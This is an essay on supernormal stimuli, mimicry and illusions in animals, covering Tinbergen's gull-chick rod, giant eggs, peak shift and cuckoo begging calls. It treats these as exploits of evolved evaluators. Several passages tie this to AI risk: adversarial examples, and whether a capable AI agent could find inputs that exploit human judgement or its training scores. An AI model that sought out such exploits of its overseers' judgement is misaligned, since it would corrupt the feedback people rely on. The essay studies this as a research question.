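# Supernormal stimuli, mimicry and perceptual illusions as physically realised exploits of evolved evaluators

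## What it means to exploit an evaluator in the physical world

A reed warbler, a small songbird of European marshes, brings a single common cuckoo chick as much food as it would bring a whole brood of its own. The warbler sets its feeding rate by the open mouths it sees and the calls it hears, and the cuckoo makes up for a weak visual display with exaggerated calling, as Kilner, Noble and Davies showed in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication* (1999).

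Animals and people can rarely observe what matters to them directly, so they rely on cues. They judge an egg by its size and speckles, a mate by colour, a meal by sweetness, and the shape of a room by its edges and shading. These cues usually work well, but some objects score higher on them than they should. Biologists have built such objects for experiments since the mid-twentieth century. Natural selection has produced others, food companies sell some, and computer scientists now calculate them for image-recognition programs. All these cases bear on how easily a searcher that must act in the physical world can find inputs that mislead an evaluator. A searcher is any process that tries variants and keeps some of them, whether or not anyone intends the result.

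### Evaluators and exploits

An evaluator is a system that responds to a stimulus or situation as if scoring it. Examples include the warbler's feeding response and a person's judgement of which of two lines is longer. If the parent warbler works harder for one set of signals than for another, an observer can describe this as a difference in score without having to find a number in the bird's brain.

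Let V(x) be the score an evaluator gives an input x, and U(x) the value that score should track. For the warbler, V is feeding effort and U is the effect of that effort on the parent's own reproduction. An exploit is an input whose score is much higher than, or different from, what the evaluator's function warrants.

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) is the closest published relative of this scheme. It calls V a proxy and U a goal, and traces the gap between them through biology, economics and neuroscience. The title refers to Hanoi in 1902, where French officials fighting plague offered one cent for every rat's tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, rats without tails turned up all over the city, and some people began to breed rats. Officials could count tails but had no practical way to count living rats. Most evaluators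 likewise cannot observe their goal, and they cannot foresee every situation in which the cue will fail to indicate it. Because they have to choose, they must also reduce what they perceive to something like a single ranking.

An exploit can arise without anyone planning it. Many female birds prefer redder males, and the red often comes from carotenoid pigments, which many biologists regard as an honest sign of condition. Some males have evolved feather structures that make their plumage look more colourful without extra pigment. John and colleagues count this as the same kind of failure as the rat tails, although in the birds it arose through mutation and mate choice alone.

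U is harder to define for people than for birds, for which biologists can at least appeal to reproduction. For a person who eats or drinks too much, U might be health, pleasure, or what the person would endorse on reflection, and these can conflict. Some economists deny that V and U can differ at all. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that an addict's drug-taking reflects the addict's preferences by definition. Anyone who calls a food or a picture an exploit of human judgement should therefore state what that judgement was for.

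### The feasible set

A high-scoring input is useless to a searcher if nothing in the world can produce it. The feasible set, F, is the set of inputs that a given searcher can physically produce. The invented numbers below illustrate the effect of F.

| Signal at the nest | V (score) | U (value to the parent) | In F? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real warbler chick | 10 | 10 | yes |
| A parasite's signal that a chick's body can produce | 12 | −20 | yes |
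| An imaginable signal that nothing can produce | 30 | −20 | no |

An input-space attacker is a searcher that can set every element of the evaluator's input directly, as a programmer can set each pixel of an image file. It can therefore reach the highest V in the table, which is 30. A physically constrained searcher can affect the evaluator only through objects, signals or actions it can produce in the world, so the most it can reach is the highest V inside F, which is 12. Since F contains only some of the conceivable inputs, the constrained searcher can never do better than the attacker and may do far worse.

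The constraint protects the evaluator only if F contains nothing that outscores the honest alternatives. Here, a parasite signal that scores 12 already beats the real chick's 10, and the parent loses 20 whether the signal scores 12 or 30. V measures how strongly the evaluator responds, not how much harm follows. If the best signal the parasite could produce had scored 9, the parent would have favoured its own chick, and the signal that scores 30 would have had no effect.

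Research on computer security has made the contrast more exact. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) separate a real object z, such as a program, from the list of numbers x = φ(z) that a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) computes from it. An attacker who works on the numbers alone looks for a change δ that makes the classifier put x + δ in the wrong category. But no working program may correspond to x + δ, and in domains like software φ usually cannot be inverted to get an object from the numbers. The attacker therefore has to alter z itself, and the alteration must meet four kinds of constraint: it must be available to the attacker, preserve what the object still has to do, leave the object plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive any filtering before the classifier.

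A cuckoo chick faces rough counterparts of all four. It can vary its signal only as far as growth and muscle allow, it has to remain a viable cuckoo, it must not provoke the parents into rejecting it, and the features of its call that matter must survive the passage through wind and reeds to a warbler's ear. Pierazzi and colleagues also describe side-effect features, the unplanned changes caused by altering a real object to shift one feature. Louder begging, likewise, burns energy and may attract a predator. *CaFA* (2025), a paper on machine classifiers for tabular data, reports that attacks computed on the numbers still often correspond to no valid record, usually because they break rules that real data obey.

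F belongs to a particular searcher, and it can grow while the evaluator stays the same. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* describes cichlid fish that live in the shells of dead snails. The experimenters offered them printed replicas, the most extreme of which lay three standard deviations above the population average. The commonest pattern was a preference that was still rising at that extreme. Fish in the wild seldom get to act on it, because such shells are scarce. The printer supplied what the lake did not. (Even these replicas were ecologically plausible, so the experiment leaves open what the fish would make of a shell outside the natural range.)

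Someone who controls a screen is close to being an input-space attacker on a human viewer, but a pixel is not quite an element of a person's input in the way it is of a classifier's. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) that the eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so a delicate pattern at the edge of a picture may never register.

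Someone attacking an image classifier is often not only free to change the image but also able to work out which changes will increase the classifier's error. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the robustness of neural networks, explains that training a network involves calculating how a small change in each of its internal parameters would raise or lower its error. The same calculus, applied to the pixels of an image, gives the gradient, which is the direction in which to nudge every pixel at once so that the error grows. A cuckoo lineage has no gradient to follow and is shaped only by which chicks fledge and which starve.

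People who study AI risk care about the difference because developers often train AI systems on scores from humans or other models. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that a scoring function that is right on nearly every natural input may still fail when it guides an enormous search for unnatural ones. How worried to be depends partly on whether a capable AI agent, which can influence human judgement only through text, images and actions, could find exploits nearly as easily as an input-space attacker.

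### Supernormal stimuli, mimicry, illusions and adversarial examples

Misleading inputs go by several names, and the names overlap because each field picked its own test for membership.

A stimulus is supernormal, whatever its origin, if it draws a stronger response than the natural object for which the response evolved. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* uses almost the same definition and gives chocolate as an example, because manufacturers tune its sugar and fat for maximal effect.

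An organism's resemblance to another organism or object is mimicry only if it evolved because it changes a receiver's behaviour. *Who Resembles Whom?*, a study of tropical reef fishes, criticises most reports of mimicry in these fishes for not seriously considering other reasons why two similar species might be found together. According to *Mimicry in motion and morphology*, more recent theory requires only that the copy be good enough to fool its receiver, whereas older theory predicted that natural selection would push towards an exact copy.

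On the usual account, an illusion is a mismatch between what is physically there and what someone perceives. It makes the evaluator's output wrong without necessarily raising a score, which is why the definition of an exploit includes the words "or differently from". *From perceptual organization to visual illusions and back* records a long dispute over whether such mismatches are errors at all. Rogers (2022), in *When is an illusion not an illusion?*, argues that the word has no coherent definition, partly because many different things could count as the "reality" from which perception departs. The objection is fair, but it matters less once the quantity being judged is specified. If the task is to say which of two discs is wider, for example, U can be measured with a ruler.

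*A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* (Rubin and Kawahara, 2023) distinguishes mimicry from illusion, a distinction that is useful for thinking about search. Mimicry reproduces the sensory information of another object. A bird that drags a wing to lead a fox away from its nest looks like an injured bird, even to a fox whose eyes work well. An illusion takes advantage of shortcuts in the receiver's processing, as when a false head on a butterfly's wing draws the attack to the wrong end. Rubin and Kawahara suggest that mimicry needs less tailoring to a particular receiver, because a faithful copy should fool any receiver that knows the original, while an illusion has to fit the way the receiver processes information.

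In machine learning, an adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a classifier err. The change is often too small for people to notice, but Elsayed and colleagues insist that this is not part of the definition. If it were, nobody could make an adversarial example for a human, because any change that alters what a person sees is perceptible. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) compares adversarial examples to optical illusions for machines. The comparison is useful but limited, because the classic illusions do not look like slightly altered photographs and nobody found them by running an optimisation against a model.

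One input can pass several of these tests, or pass none of them clearly. Kilner and colleagues say that the cuckoo succeeds by tuning into its hosts' sensory predispositions, not by mimicking the begging of a warbler brood. Other ornithologists call the same sort of begging a supernormal stimulus, which is compatible with that account.

The names also obscure whether anyone benefits from the exploit, a difference that matters more for search. When someone benefits, each success leads to more of whatever worked, so the exploit can improve. The cuckoo benefits, and so does the maker of a snack. An experimenter with a dummy egg learns something but does not live off the bird's mistake, and most illusions benefit no one. Sometimes nobody is even searching for an exploit. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male Australian beetles were trying to mate with discarded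 brown beer bottles. This harmed the beetles and benefited no one, so the bottles did not evolve to attract them better.

### Four questions about reachability

Reachability is how likely a given searcher is to find and produce an exploit with the feedback, time and resources it has. It breaks down into four questions, which apply to every case:

1. Does an exploit exist?
2. Can the searcher make it?
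3. Can the searcher find it with the feedback available?
4. Does it keep working once the target can respond?

John and colleagues come close to claiming that exploits always exist. They expect that wherever many causes can raise the proxy without raising the goal, some action will raise only the proxy. They also expect more such actions in more complex systems, though they admit that this idea has not been rigorously tested. Some cues are harder to exploit than others. Biologists call a cue an index signal when its causal link to the underlying quality is so tight that an animal cannot fake it. With a true index, V and U rise together, so there are few exploits to find.

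Whether the exploit can be made depends on F, but finding it is a separate problem. A chick may be well able to produce a signal worth 12, yet that signal may never arise. John and colleagues write that even random sampling or mutation will "sooner or later" hit on whatever raises the proxy most efficiently, but this depends heavily on how many tries are available. A lineage of parasites can search for thousands of generations and lose any number of chicks along the way, whereas a swindler with one wary victim may get only one try.

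A searcher that can run only a few trials on its target evaluator can practise on a surrogate model, which stands in for that evaluator. This works only if the exploit transfers, meaning that it also succeeds on the target. Elsayed and colleagues used ten image classifiers as a surrogate for human sight, and the resulting pictures swayed people who saw them for less than a tenth of a second. But an exploit can also fail on a new evaluator, or even have the opposite effect. Tian, Han and colleagues found in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) that the calls of cuckoo chicks from reed warbler nests made barn swallow parents feed their young less often. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle surrounded by larger circles looks smaller than an equal circle surrounded by smaller ones. According to the studies that Rubin and Kawahara review,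 people, dolphins and goldfish see the illusion, baboons do not, and dogs, chickens and pigeons err in the opposite direction.

A target can respond within seconds by looking again, within a lifetime by learning, or over generations by evolving. John and colleagues expect the gap between proxy and goal to stay narrower where the evaluator is under selection, and to persist where its mistakes do it little harm. Learning does not always favour the target. In an experiment that Rubin and Kawahara describe, domestic chicks that had already met twigs were slower to approach twig-like caterpillars than chicks that had not, so the disguise depended on experience. A response can also come too late to undo the damage. When Hanoi's officials ended their bounty programme, people released the rats they had been keeping for it, which were now worthless.

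## Gull chicks, giant eggs and Tinbergen's supernormal stimuli

A newly hatched herring gull gets its food by pecking at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red spot near the tip of the lower half. When the chick pecks at the spot, the parent brings up half-digested food. Here V is the chick's rate of pecking, and U is the food that the pecking brings. A chick that fails to peck starves, so V should be high for a parent's bill and low for most other things.

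The Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen, who won a Nobel prize in 1973 for his work on animal behaviour, argued that chicks hatch with this response and that a few features of the parent are enough to set it off. Relying on a few features works well in ordinary life. A male stickleback, a small fish with a red throat in the breeding season, attacks many kinds of red object, but nearly every red object that enters his territory is a rival. It can fail when someone shows an animal objects it would not normally meet. Tinbergen showed chicks such objects to find out which features mattered, and some of them set off the response better than a real gull did.

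### The cardboard heads and the red rod

Tinbergen began the work in 1947 and published the full study with A. C. Perdeck in 1950. They made cardboard gull heads that differed in one feature at a time, moved each head in front of a chick and counted the pecks. The chicks came from wild nests soon after hatching, and the experimenters imitated the parents' call to attract them. One series of heads kept the yellow bill and varied the colour of the spot. Another had grey bills with spots that ran from white to black, which separated contrast from colour, and chicks pecked more at the spots that stood out more. Hailman's summary of the herring gull results, in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, is that neither the shape of the head nor its presence had any effect.

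The most effective model was a long, thin red rod with no head and three white rings near its pointed end. Ross-Smith's doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (2009), describes two milder exaggerations from the same study: a cardboard head with an unusually long, narrow bill, and a ringed red spot on a plain rectangle of card.

Tinbergen and Perdeck designed the rod without knowing anything about the chick's nervous system. They started from the natural object, changed it piece by piece and used the peck counts to decide what to try next. The rod has the features that had drawn more pecks on the model heads, which were redness, thinness and strong contrast.

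Chicks also peck at red objects they find for themselves. In *Zilvermeeuwennieuws*, an article of herring gull news for Dutch naturalists, Tinbergen (1955) prints a letter from a ten-year-old who had heard one of his radio talks. She wrote that a young gull, barely able to fly, had walked up to her younger sister and pecked hard at a very red scab on her knee.

### What the original data showed

The first data did not favour red, although the red spot became a textbook example. Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden University, where Tinbergen had worked before moving to Oxford, had access to the data from the first experiment. Machteld (2013), his former doctoral student, recalls that ten Cate noticed discrepancies between the data sheets and the published figures and, after some thought, decided that he ought to publish them.

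In the data Tinbergen published in 1948, chicks pecked more at a black spot than at a red one. He later blamed the design of the experiment, because he had shown the red-spotted head more often than the others and so given the chicks more time to lose interest in it. He adjusted the figures to allow for this, but later accounts left out the correction. In 1955, for example, Tinbergen cited the 1948 article for the finding that newly hatched chicks peck at all red objects within reach. Ten Cate found in a 2009 essay that successive accounts described the experiment's timing, method and results less and less accurately. The later accounts presented an experiment in which every head appeared equally often, but no such experiment had taken place.

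Some of ten Cate's students suggested running the experiment. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) used replicas of the original heads and tried both designs. When they showed the red-spotted head more often than the rest, as Tinbergen had, it did not rank first. When they showed all the heads equally often, it ranked first and the order of the others stayed the same. They also confirmed that the red-spotted head had ranked lower in Tinbergen's design because frequent showing made the chicks lose interest in it disproportionately fast.

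Tinbergen guessed right about the chicks, and his adjusted figures match the replication's results reasonably well, but for sixty years the evidence was weaker than people believed. The chicks do prefer red when all the heads get equal exposure. The replication tested the colour and position of the spot, but not the rod.

Repeated testing also made the exploit harder to find, because each test changed the chick a little. An experimenter who naturally keeps returning to the most promising model weakens the chick's response to it, and may wrongly conclude that another model works better. Tinbergen's peck counts misled him this way, and he corrected the error only because he already suspected the answer.

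### The rod on trial

The best measurements of the rod come from Ross-Smith, who tested lesser black-backed gull chicks between 2006 and 2008 on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel. Tinbergen and Perdeck had not tested their rod statistically. The lesser black-backed gull is a close relative of the herring gull and has the same red spot. Ross-Smith put each chick in a round tub, held a model about two centimetres in front of it, and counted its pecks for 30 seconds, starting with the first peck.

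Chicks either could not tell a good likeness from a crude one or had no preference between them. Real heads from dead gulls drew 17.1 pecks on average and flat card heads drew 17.3, although the paint on the card reflected light quite differently from a living bill. In another test, Ross-Smith removed the red spot, or swapped it with the corner of the mouth, and found no significant change in pecking. That test had only nine chicks, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, but even in that sample the rod drew more pecks than any of the heads.

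The rod's advantage over the card head varied too much between experiments for a single figure to describe the size of this exploit. With 31 chicks that had hatched in an incubator and never seen a parent, the rod drew 21.7 pecks against 17.1 for the head, or 27 per cent more. With 22 others it drew twice as many as the head, 20.9 against 10.4. With a further 22 the difference was 22.0 against 20.1, too small to be significant. The rod's score was nearly the same each time, while the head's ranged from 10.4 to 20.1. In the last of these experiments most of the other models shared at least three features with the rod, and Ross-Smith suspects that so much stimulation had made the chicks readier to peck at anything.

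In the experiment where the rod did best, Ross-Smith also gave the ordinary head one feature of the rod at a time:

| Model | Pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary card head | 10.4 |
| Head with a very thin bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a bill twice as long | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill and yellow spot | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Red rod with three white rings | 20.9 |

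The white stripes, which no gull has, accounted for most of the increase in pecking. The four separate gains add up to 10.95 pecks, and the rod, which has all four features, gained 10.5. Ethologists, the biologists who study animal behaviour in Tinbergen's tradition, call this additive effect heterogeneous summation. Four features that can each be present or absent give sixteen possible models, but if the gains simply add, a searcher can find the best one with five tests, one of the plain head and one of the head with each feature alone.

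The gains from individual features did not add up when Ross-Smith removed features instead of adding them. A head with a long, thin, red bill and no stripes drew 14.0 pecks, although adding the gains would predict more than the 20.1 drawn by the plain head in the same experiment. Stripes still mattered most in both experiments, followed by red. A searcher who varied one feature at a time would therefore have known what to build, despite misjudging the size of the effects.

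Exaggerating a feature that attracted chicks did not always draw more pecks. Ross-Smith painted knitting needles of seven thicknesses and found that chicks pecked most at those of 3 and 4.5 millimetres, which drew 18.6 pecks each. The thinnest needle, at 1 millimetre, drew 13.3 and the thickest, at 12 millimetres, drew 15.7. When chicks could choose between two red strips of card, one plain and one with three white stripes, they nearly ignored the plain one. With stripes 3 millimetres wide, the striped card drew 16.3 pecks and the plain card 1.4. Stripes along the whole length of the card generally did no better than three at the end.

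### What the rod resembles

Tinbergen and Perdeck proposed that the rod mimics what a chick sees when it crouches under its parent and looks up. From below, the bill looks narrow and the spot looks like a long red streak. Ross-Smith tested this with a card model of the underside of a gull's head. The model drew 16.2 pecks, no more than the ordinary side view and far fewer than the rod. Pecking at the rod also grew stronger over the first two days of life, whereas Tinbergen and Perdeck had linked the response to the first feed.

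Ross-Smith leans towards food as the explanation. Young chicks eat worms and other segmented, reddish prey, and the chicks she tested preferred striped food to plain. Other researchers had noticed in 1981 that gull chicks peep at models of a head but stay fairly quiet in front of a rod, as if they took the head for a parent and the rod for food. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran has suggested instead that the rod works through an accident of the chick's wiring, and Ross-Smith grants that her experiments cannot rule this out. If the food explanation is right, the chick would be scoring the head and the rod with different evaluators, one for parents and one for prey, that happen to produce the same output.

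The rod's appeal may also be partly local to certain gulls. In June 1959 Hailman showed cardboard heads to chicks of the laughing gull, an American species whose adults have no red spot. A long, thin bill drew 20.7 pecks a minute and a normal one 26.8. With nine chicks the difference was not significant, but there was no sign of the extra response that Tinbergen and Perdeck had reported. Hailman's chicks also needed more of the gull. A complete head drew 19.2 pecks a minute in a separate series, and a bill without a head only 7.1. (He used a bill on a head and not a striped rod, so his result says little about the stripes.)

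A parent is not always the best stimulus for its own young. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* reports that chicks pecked more at a red beak with a black tip, which adults have in winter, than at the plain red beak adults have in the breeding season.

Gulls have not evolved stripes, despite their effectiveness, though they plausibly could have, since the razorbill, a related seabird, has a white stripe across its bill. Ross-Smith suggests that overexcited chicks would waste energy and might keep pecking at the bill when they should turn to the food. She adds that the red spot also signals a gull's condition to other adults, which white stripes might not do. Parents and chicks also mostly share the same interests here. A parent gains little from a chick that pecks harder than it needs to, whereas a cuckoo chick benefits from every extra meal that its begging calls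 bring.

### How quickly chicks learn

A chick's response changes within hours. In several of Ross-Smith's experiments, chicks pecked less at the later models, although they saw each model only once, with about twenty minutes between models. She thinks they were getting used to the room, or learning that nothing in it would feed them. The other models a chick saw that day also affected its response to the ordinary head, which was twice as high among chicks that had seen mostly rod-like models as among chicks whose models each had only one of the rod's features.

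Over several days, food can override the preferences that chicks hatch with. Ross-Smith cites experiments in which gull chicks learned to prefer the heads of other species when pecking at them brought food. Ross-Smith also cites a black-headed gull chick that was fostered by kittiwakes and pecked like a kittiwake chick by its third day. Black-headed gull chicks also learn to ignore an unrewarding model, gradually ceasing to respond to its red bill if no food follows.

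The rod may be harder to unlearn. Heavier chicks from wild nests, which had probably spent more time with their parents, pecked less at flat card heads and more at real ones. Their response to the rod did not decline in this way, and it did not depend on which other models a chick had seen. But all these tests were short, and none offered a chick an unrewarding rod day after day, so they don't show how long the exploit lasts against a target that can learn.

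### Giant eggs

Adult gulls make similar mistakes with eggs. When an egg rolls out of the nest, the parent pulls it back. Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen, used this habit in the 1950s and 1960s to test what a gull will treat as an egg. According to *Baerends' eggs*, a short account from the University of Groningen's museum, he painted about two hundred dummy eggs with different patterns and also made glass, square and giant ones. He then took his students to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling, replaced real eggs with the dummies and watched the gulls.

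No gull tried to recover a flat egg, and the gulls did not favour square ones. But they did all they could to recover big objects with rounded corners. According to the museum's account, neither speckles nor colour mattered much. That is probably too simple, because Ross-Smith, citing Baerends's later work among other studies, lists both egg colour and size among the features that can draw a supernormal response from incubating birds.

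The gull's response therefore keeps increasing with egg size, even beyond the size of the eggs gulls lay, but it collapses when the outline is no longer rounded. Someone searching for a supernormal stimulus has to find the feature that can be exaggerated and leave the others unchanged. Someone who made an egg both larger and less rounded would have wrongly concluded that gulls dislike large eggs.

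It is hard to establish whether a direction is truly open, because a preference could still decline beyond the range tested. Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Endless forms of sexual selection*, call a preference open-ended if it shows no decrease within the interval considered. The cichlids' preference for extreme printed shells was open-ended only in this sense. Ross-Smith's knitting needles covered a wide enough range of thicknesses to show the response rise and then fall.

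### One-sided selection

In 1975 the psychologist John Staddon proposed that natural selection can leave an animal preferring something else to the real thing because selection often acts on a response in only one direction.

In an invented case, gulls' eggs have size 5, the pebbles around the nest have size 4, and nothing in the colony has size 7. If p(x) is how often a gull meets an object of size x, b(x) is the benefit of retrieving it, and V(x) is how strongly the gull responds, then the average benefit of the response is roughly the sum of p(x) × b(x) × V(x) over all sizes. Selection will lower V(4), because gulls meet pebbles and waste time on them. But p(7) is zero, so V(7) can take any value without changing the average benefit.

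This explains why nothing stops a gull from preferring a giant egg, but not why it would prefer one. The preference can arise because a nervous system does not set V separately for each size. An easy way to respond more to 5 than to 4 is to respond more to whatever is bigger, and a rule of that kind also produces stronger responses to sizes above 5.

The same reasoning could account for the limits on shape. If flat and angular objects are common around a nest and large round ones are not, a gull that fetched anything flat would have been at a disadvantage. This explanation is plausible, but it is easy to produce once the result is known. A firmer prediction of Staddon's idea is that if birds regularly meet round objects larger than their eggs, their preference should level off or decline at larger sizes.

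An animal's evaluator is reliable over the inputs that its ancestors met often enough for errors to matter. Tinbergen and Baerends had paint, card and glass, so their feasible set was larger than the one in which gulls evolved, and the supernormal stimuli they found were outside that smaller set.

### Peak shift

Learning produces a similar displacement, which psychologists call peak shift. In 1959 the psychologist H. M. Hanson trained pigeons by rewarding them with food for pecking at a light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, a yellowish green, but not for pecking at a light of slightly longer wavelength. When he then showed them other colours, they pecked most at around 540 nanometres, a shift away from the unrewarded wavelength.

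The usual explanation is that the animal learns two tendencies and extends both to similar stimuli. Reward for responding to one stimulus builds a tendency to respond, which is strongest for that stimulus and weaker for stimuli less like it. Lack of reward for responding to another stimulus builds a tendency to hold back, which weakens in the same way. The animal's behaviour reflects the difference between the two tendencies.

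Suppose that the tendency to respond is a bell curve centred at 5 and that the tendency to hold back is a bell curve half as high centred at 4, both with a standard deviation of 1:

V(x) = e^(−(x−5)²/2) − ½ e^(−(x−4)²/2)

| x | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | V(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.303 | 0.697 |
| 5.29 | 0.959 | 0.218 | 0.741 |
| 6 | 0.607 | 0.068 | 0.539 |
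| 7 | 0.135 | 0.006 | 0.130 |

A small step above 5 barely lowers the first curve, which is flat at its top, but clearly lowers the second, which is steep there. The two effects balance where the slope of V is zero, which is where x − 5 = ½(x − 4)e^(4.5−x). This gives x ≈ 5.29, so the animal now responds most strongly to a stimulus that has never brought it a reward.

In this example, the peak response is only about 6 per cent higher than the response to the rewarded stimulus at 5, and by 6 the response has already fallen below that level. Stronger inhibition makes the exploit larger. If the inhibition curve is as high as the excitation curve, the peak moves to about 5.54 and is 42 per cent higher than the response at 5. An evaluator that has learned to respond strongly against a similar stimulus is thus more open to exaggeration in the direction away from that stimulus.

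Peak shift cannot fully explain the gull chicks' preference. Ross-Smith's incubator chicks preferred the rod before they had seen a parent or eaten a meal, so they had had no chance to learn what not to respond to. Selection over many generations would have had to take the place of the training that pigeons receive. Ross-Smith notes that some researchers regard the inherited and learned effects as essentially the same, while others place them at opposite ends of a scale, according to how much depends on experience. She also notes that peak shift, unlike the inherited effect, can only exaggerate a feature that already exists. No gull has white rings on its bill, so the rod's rings fit the theory only if the chick responds to contrast in general, as Tinbergen and Perdeck thought.

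### Hidden preferences in neural networks

Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak argued in 1993 that any recognition system should be expected to have preferences of this kind. They used an artificial neural network, a program in which simple units pass weighted signals to one another, to represent a female bird. The network received a schematic picture of a bird on a small grid of cells and produced a single number, the strength of its response. Enquist and Arak varied copies of the network at random and kept those that best distinguished males of their own species from other images. Once the networks could do this reliably, they responded more strongly to some new pictures than to the males they had evolved to recognise. Enquist and Arak called these hidden preferences, because they cannot be observed until a suitable stimulus appears. When they let the pictures of males change too, the males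 evolved exaggerated features that exploited the networks' biases.

Even a network with one weight shows why. Suppose males of the right species have tails of length 2 and males of the wrong species have tails of length 1. If the network computes V = tail length − 1.5 and responds whenever V is positive, it sorts them perfectly. A male of the right species scores 0.5, and a male with a tail of length 3 scores 1.5. Many other rules would sort the two species equally well, and some would reject the longer tail, but the task doesn't favour those rules.

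Some real animals prefer features that their own species lacks, and Ross-Smith lists several examples. Female least auklets, small seabirds whose males have no crest, favour males with an artificial one. Females of a tropical frog species prefer mating calls that end with an extra sound their own males never make. Some male bees prefer an orchid's scent to that of their own females. These cases fit the idea of hidden preferences, but they do not show that recognition alone produced those preferences. Females of several fish species, for instance, like red males, most likely because red indicates nutritious food. Such a preference is useful in its original setting and becomes a weakness only when it carries over to another.

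Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected in 1995 that the networks were too simple to represent a real animal's nervous system, so a bias found in them might be a property of the model and not of recognition in general. The one-weight rule above, for example, gives ever higher scores to longer tails because a single weight allows nothing else. A network with more units, trained on a wider range of wrong answers, could respond most to a tail of length 2 and reject length 3. It would still have hidden preferences, since there would be pictures its training did not cover, but these need not favour exaggeration. The criticism does not refute the claim that untested regions exist, but evidence from animals is needed to show that evaluators generally score exaggeration highly within them.

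In 2002 Masashi Kamo, Stefano Ghirlanda and Enquist simulated receivers that inherit the ability to recognise signals and receivers that learn it, again with neural networks. They looked for the conditions under which learned recognition leads to more exaggerated signals than inherited recognition does. They argued that receiver biases can drive signals to become costly and extreme, whereas the advantage of being easier to learn generally cannot. In 2019 Lindsay and colleagues suggested that receiver bias, whether it comes from the senses, later processing or learning, may be the right default explanation for extravagant ornaments.

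Learning can create a preference for an exaggerated stimulus or remove one. It gave Hanson's pigeons a preference for a colour that had never fed them, and it makes black-headed gull chicks give up on a bill that brings no food. The outcome depends on whether the animal finds out what the exaggerated object is worth. A chick that pecks at a stick goes hungry and can learn to stop within a few days. A female that mates with a male whose tail is longer than usual still has offspring, so she may never get any sign that the tail was uninformative.

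## Cuckoos and cowbirds that exploit parental care

Common cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of smaller birds, which raise the chicks. A female cuckoo flies to a nest in the afternoon, removes one egg, lays her own in its place and leaves within ten seconds. Her chick hatches first. A few hours later, still naked and blind, it pushes everything else out of the nest. The foster parents feed it for about five weeks, even when it has grown to six times their weight. Birds that live this way are called brood parasites, and the birds they exploit are called hosts.

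Reed warblers that accept a cuckoo lose their whole brood, whereas Tinbergen's gull chicks wasted only a few pecks on a painted rod. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) offers two explanations for why hosts accept the parasite. They may not yet have had time to evolve a defence, or they may already be doing the best they can with the cues they have. To choose between these explanations, we need to know what the parents respond to and what they would lose by being more careful.

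### Mouths and voices

A reed warbler arriving with food sees its chicks' open mouths, called gapes, and hears their begging calls. The total gape area grows with the number and size of the chicks, and the chicks call faster when they are hungrier. The parents combine the two signals, and Kilner and colleagues found that together they indicate the brood's need more accurately than either does alone.

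A cuckoo chick has only one mouth, but its large size alone might make hosts work harder to feed it. In 1998 Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble tested this by replacing reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick as heavy as a cuckoo chick. The warblers fed these chicks less than they would have fed a cuckoo, and only about as much as a single chick of their own.

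A lone reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, a whole warbler brood 3.6 times, and a lone cuckoo chick 5.6 times. Blackbird and thrush chicks call only about once a second. The experimenters therefore played cuckoo calls from a loudspeaker beside the blackbird or thrush chick. The warblers then fed the chick as much as they would have fed a cuckoo, and recorded calls of a whole warbler brood had the same effect.

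To test whether any extra noise at a nest makes parents work harder, experimenters played recordings at nests with ordinary warbler broods. The calls of a cuckoo or of a brood increased feeding, but the calls of one warbler chick made no difference.

A simplified rule shows how the two signals could combine. Let V = A + C, where A is the area of gape, measured in warbler mouths, and C is the number of calls per second. The call rates below are measured. The equal weights are invented, and so is the assumption that a cuckoo's or blackbird's mouth counts as two warbler mouths.

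| At the nest | A | C | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four warbler chicks | 4 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| One cuckoo | 2 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| One blackbird chick | 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| One blackbird chick, with brood calls from a loudspeaker | 2 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| One blackbird chick, with cuckoo calls from a loudspeaker | 2 | 6.6 | 8.6 |

A parent that adds together the open mouths it sees and the begging calls it hears lets a surplus of one cue make up for a shortage of the other. A parent that compared the two could detect a cuckoo, because one chick should not sound like four. But the cues nearly always agree in nests without a parasite, so the comparison would rarely help.

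In 1998 the team described the cuckoo's calls as mimicking a brood, but Kilner and colleagues rejected that description a year later. Later recordings by Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) support the rejection. They compared the calls of chicks from four host species with those of the cuckoos that specialise on each. The structure of the notes differed between the hosts but not between their cuckoos, so the cuckoos were not copying the sound of particular host chicks.

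### Why the cuckoo asks for no more

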